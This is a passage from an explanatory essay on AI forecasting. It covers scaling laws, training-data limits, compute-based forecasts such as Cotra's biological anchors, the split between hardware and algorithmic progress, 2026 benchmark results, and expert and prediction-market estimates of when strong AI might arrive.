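The returns also diminish. Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a language model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the computing used for training. A tenfold increase in computing cuts the error by about 11%, and a 780-fold increase cuts it by about 28%. Small improvements in prediction can bring large improvements in particular skills, as the arithmetic results show, but the formula doesn't predict which skills will appear or when.

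Data may also run short. The usual rule, from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), is that training text should grow with the square root of computing. A 780-fold increase in computing would then call for about 28 times as much text. A developer who now uses 30 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, would want about 840 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) that people have published only about 300 trillion usable tokens. Developers can make up part of the shortage by using computing to produce new training data, letting models practise on problems whose answers a program can check. This works much less well in fields where only experience shows who was right.

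The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised a different objection in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that people still build in their knowledge, but now do it through the design of the network and the preparation of its data. Image-recognition networks, for example, work well partly because their designers built in the fact that a cat remains a cat when it moves across the picture. Sutton's claim is compatible with this objection, because he was comparing methods and did not say that computing could replace them. But the objection rules out a stronger reading of his claim, in which faster computers would eventually make human ingenuity unnecessary.

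### Forecasting from the computing required

If learning turns computing into general ability, forecasters can try to estimate how much computing strong AI needs and when somebody could afford it. Cotra did this in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), basing her estimates on biology. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years, which suggests one possible amount of computing for training a machine. At the other extreme, she estimated that all the brains in the history of evolution had performed about 10⁴¹ operations.

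She gave most weight to estimates between these extremes, which were based on how much training a neural network roughly the size of the brain might need. She assumed that the price of an operation would halve every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the number of operations required every two or three years, and that spending would eventually reach 1% of the largest economy's output. From this she estimated about a 50% chance of transformative AI by the early 2050s.

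The highest figure leaves little hope of reaching strong AI by simulating the whole of evolution. In the middle hardware forecast for 2050, a computer drawing 200 gigawatts would need nearly 30 million years to perform 10⁴¹ operations. The blog post *The Singularity, AI and IEEE* (2008) is also pessimistic, based on a crude estimate of the computing that nature used. It cites the computer scientist Eric Baum, who argued that evolution had compressed a huge amount of information into our genes and brains, and that AI would somehow have to replicate this. Researchers could take shortcuts that evolution could not, by selecting directly for intelligence and reusing designs that already work, but they would then be supplying much of the answer themselves.

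In 2013, Yudkowsky called attempts to predict AI by graphing Moore's law "entirely pointless", because better algorithms keep changing how much computing power AI would need. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he made a similar criticism of Cotra's forecast and compared it with one by Moravec, whose estimate of the brain's computing power had pointed to strong AI in about 2010.

Some later evidence supports him. Training runs had passed 10²⁴ operations by 2022 without producing transformative AI, although Cotra had given that estimate little weight. Algorithms also improved much faster than she had assumed. In 2022, after two years of new evidence, she moved her median by more than a decade, to about 2040. But "entirely pointless" was too harsh. Models trained with more computing kept becoming more capable, and anyone who had closely followed the growth of computing would have been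 less surprised by them than most people were.

### Computing or algorithms?

According to Epoch AI's estimates, AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations to train in 2012, and xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025, a billion times as many. Cheaper computing, including the switch to less precise arithmetic, accounts for at most about a thousandfold increase. Most of the remaining millionfold increase came from using more chips for longer. AlexNet's creators used two graphics cards for about six days, whereas leading developers now spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one model. Larger budgets therefore account for much of what people attribute to faster computers.

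Algorithms also improved. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared over 200 language-model results and found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. But they attributed roughly 60–95% of the overall improvement to increased computing.

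*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) questions how to interpret such figures. The earlier research implied that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient over those years. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations one at a time from small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold, leaving most of the improvement unexplained.

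They found most of the missing gain by training models of different sizes. The transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models since 2017, outperformed the older LSTM design by a margin that grew with computing. By extrapolating this advantage to the largest models, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain. Progress had been much slower for small models, so the value of the new algorithm depended on having enough computing to use it.

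This is one reason why nobody can neatly divide the credit between hardware and algorithms. Another is that the search for better algorithms uses computing. Hardware also influences which methods succeed. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time, while a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once. Chips were gaining throughput much faster than sequential speed, which gave the transformer an advantage.

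The record suggests that speed contributes to machine intelligence but is not enough by itself. If developers had only had the algorithms of 2012, they would probably have built much weaker language models on 2025 hardware than they did. They also could not have built today's large models with the hardware and budgets of 2012, even using 2025 algorithms.

Faster hardware would also let many more people look for better methods. In the middle forecast, a training run that costs $500 million in 2026 would cost about $640,000 in 2050. Thousands of universities and companies could then afford experiments that only a few developers can pay for now.

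### General systems in late 2026

Recent progress has been fast on several measures of general ability. METR estimates the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a figure of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, although METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. The tasks mostly involve software, so they don't cover the full range of human work.

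ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing the flexibility that the dog lacked. It gives a system unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.5%. In September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the standard supporting software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of the task. Chips hardly improved in those six months, so faster hardware can't explain the jump. The foundation does not claim that the model has general intelligence.

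Open-ended research remains harder. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents unpublished research questions from two projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are weak evidence about research in general, but they show that a system can do the technical work of a project without the judgement needed to produce a sound result.

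Whether these systems already count as strong AI depends on how one weighs their breadth against such failures, but they are much closer to it than AI was when Walsh wrote about the dog.

### How likely is 2050 without strong AI?

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median date is 2050. This implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%) and a 60% chance of no AGI by that date. These figures are approximate because combining two medians does not necessarily give any one expert's view.

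The survey's definition is also demanding, requiring a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A machine with the general ability of an ordinary person would count as strong AI but could fall well short of that standard. The institute has noted that, judging by recent test results, the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress. For both reasons, the chance of no strong AI by 2050 is probably below 60%.

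Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, expect much earlier dates. On 26 July 2026, the median forecasts on its list of AGI questions were August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". To count as weakly general, a single system must pass several tests, including a school exam and an old video game. To count as the first general AI system, it must also pass a long adversarial Turing test and assemble a complicated model car. This second definition is stricter than the institute's because it requires physical skill, but it is also much easier in one way, because a machine could pass every test without matching the best people in every office job.

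Some people inside AI companies expect even faster progress. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by the end of 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028. His forecast covers only AI research, so it could come true before machines match people at everything else. Clark knows more than most about unpublished systems, but his company benefits if investors believe powerful AI is close.

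The AI pioneer Yann LeCun is among the doubters. He calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). If he is right, developers could spend many years improving systems that never become fully general. But 2050 is 24 years away, and only 14 years passed between AlexNet and the systems of 2026, so there is time for a different method.

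People might also decide not to build strong AI. Hutter agreed with Chalmers that this was the most likely obstacle to a singularity, though he did not think it very likely. Vinge thought the economic and military advantages of automation were so large that a ban would only ensure that someone else gained them first. Bostrom expected strong political opposition to become possible only as machines approached human ability, which is roughly where the debate is now. A lasting ban would probably have to cover large training runs, and falling computing costs would make it harder to enforce.

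The chance of reaching 2050 without strong AI therefore depends on how fast computers become. In the high hardware forecast, a training run that now costs $500 million would cost less than $8,000, so a graduate student could afford one. If millions of people could experiment on that scale and nobody had yet built strong AI, the obstacle would almost certainly be something other than speed.
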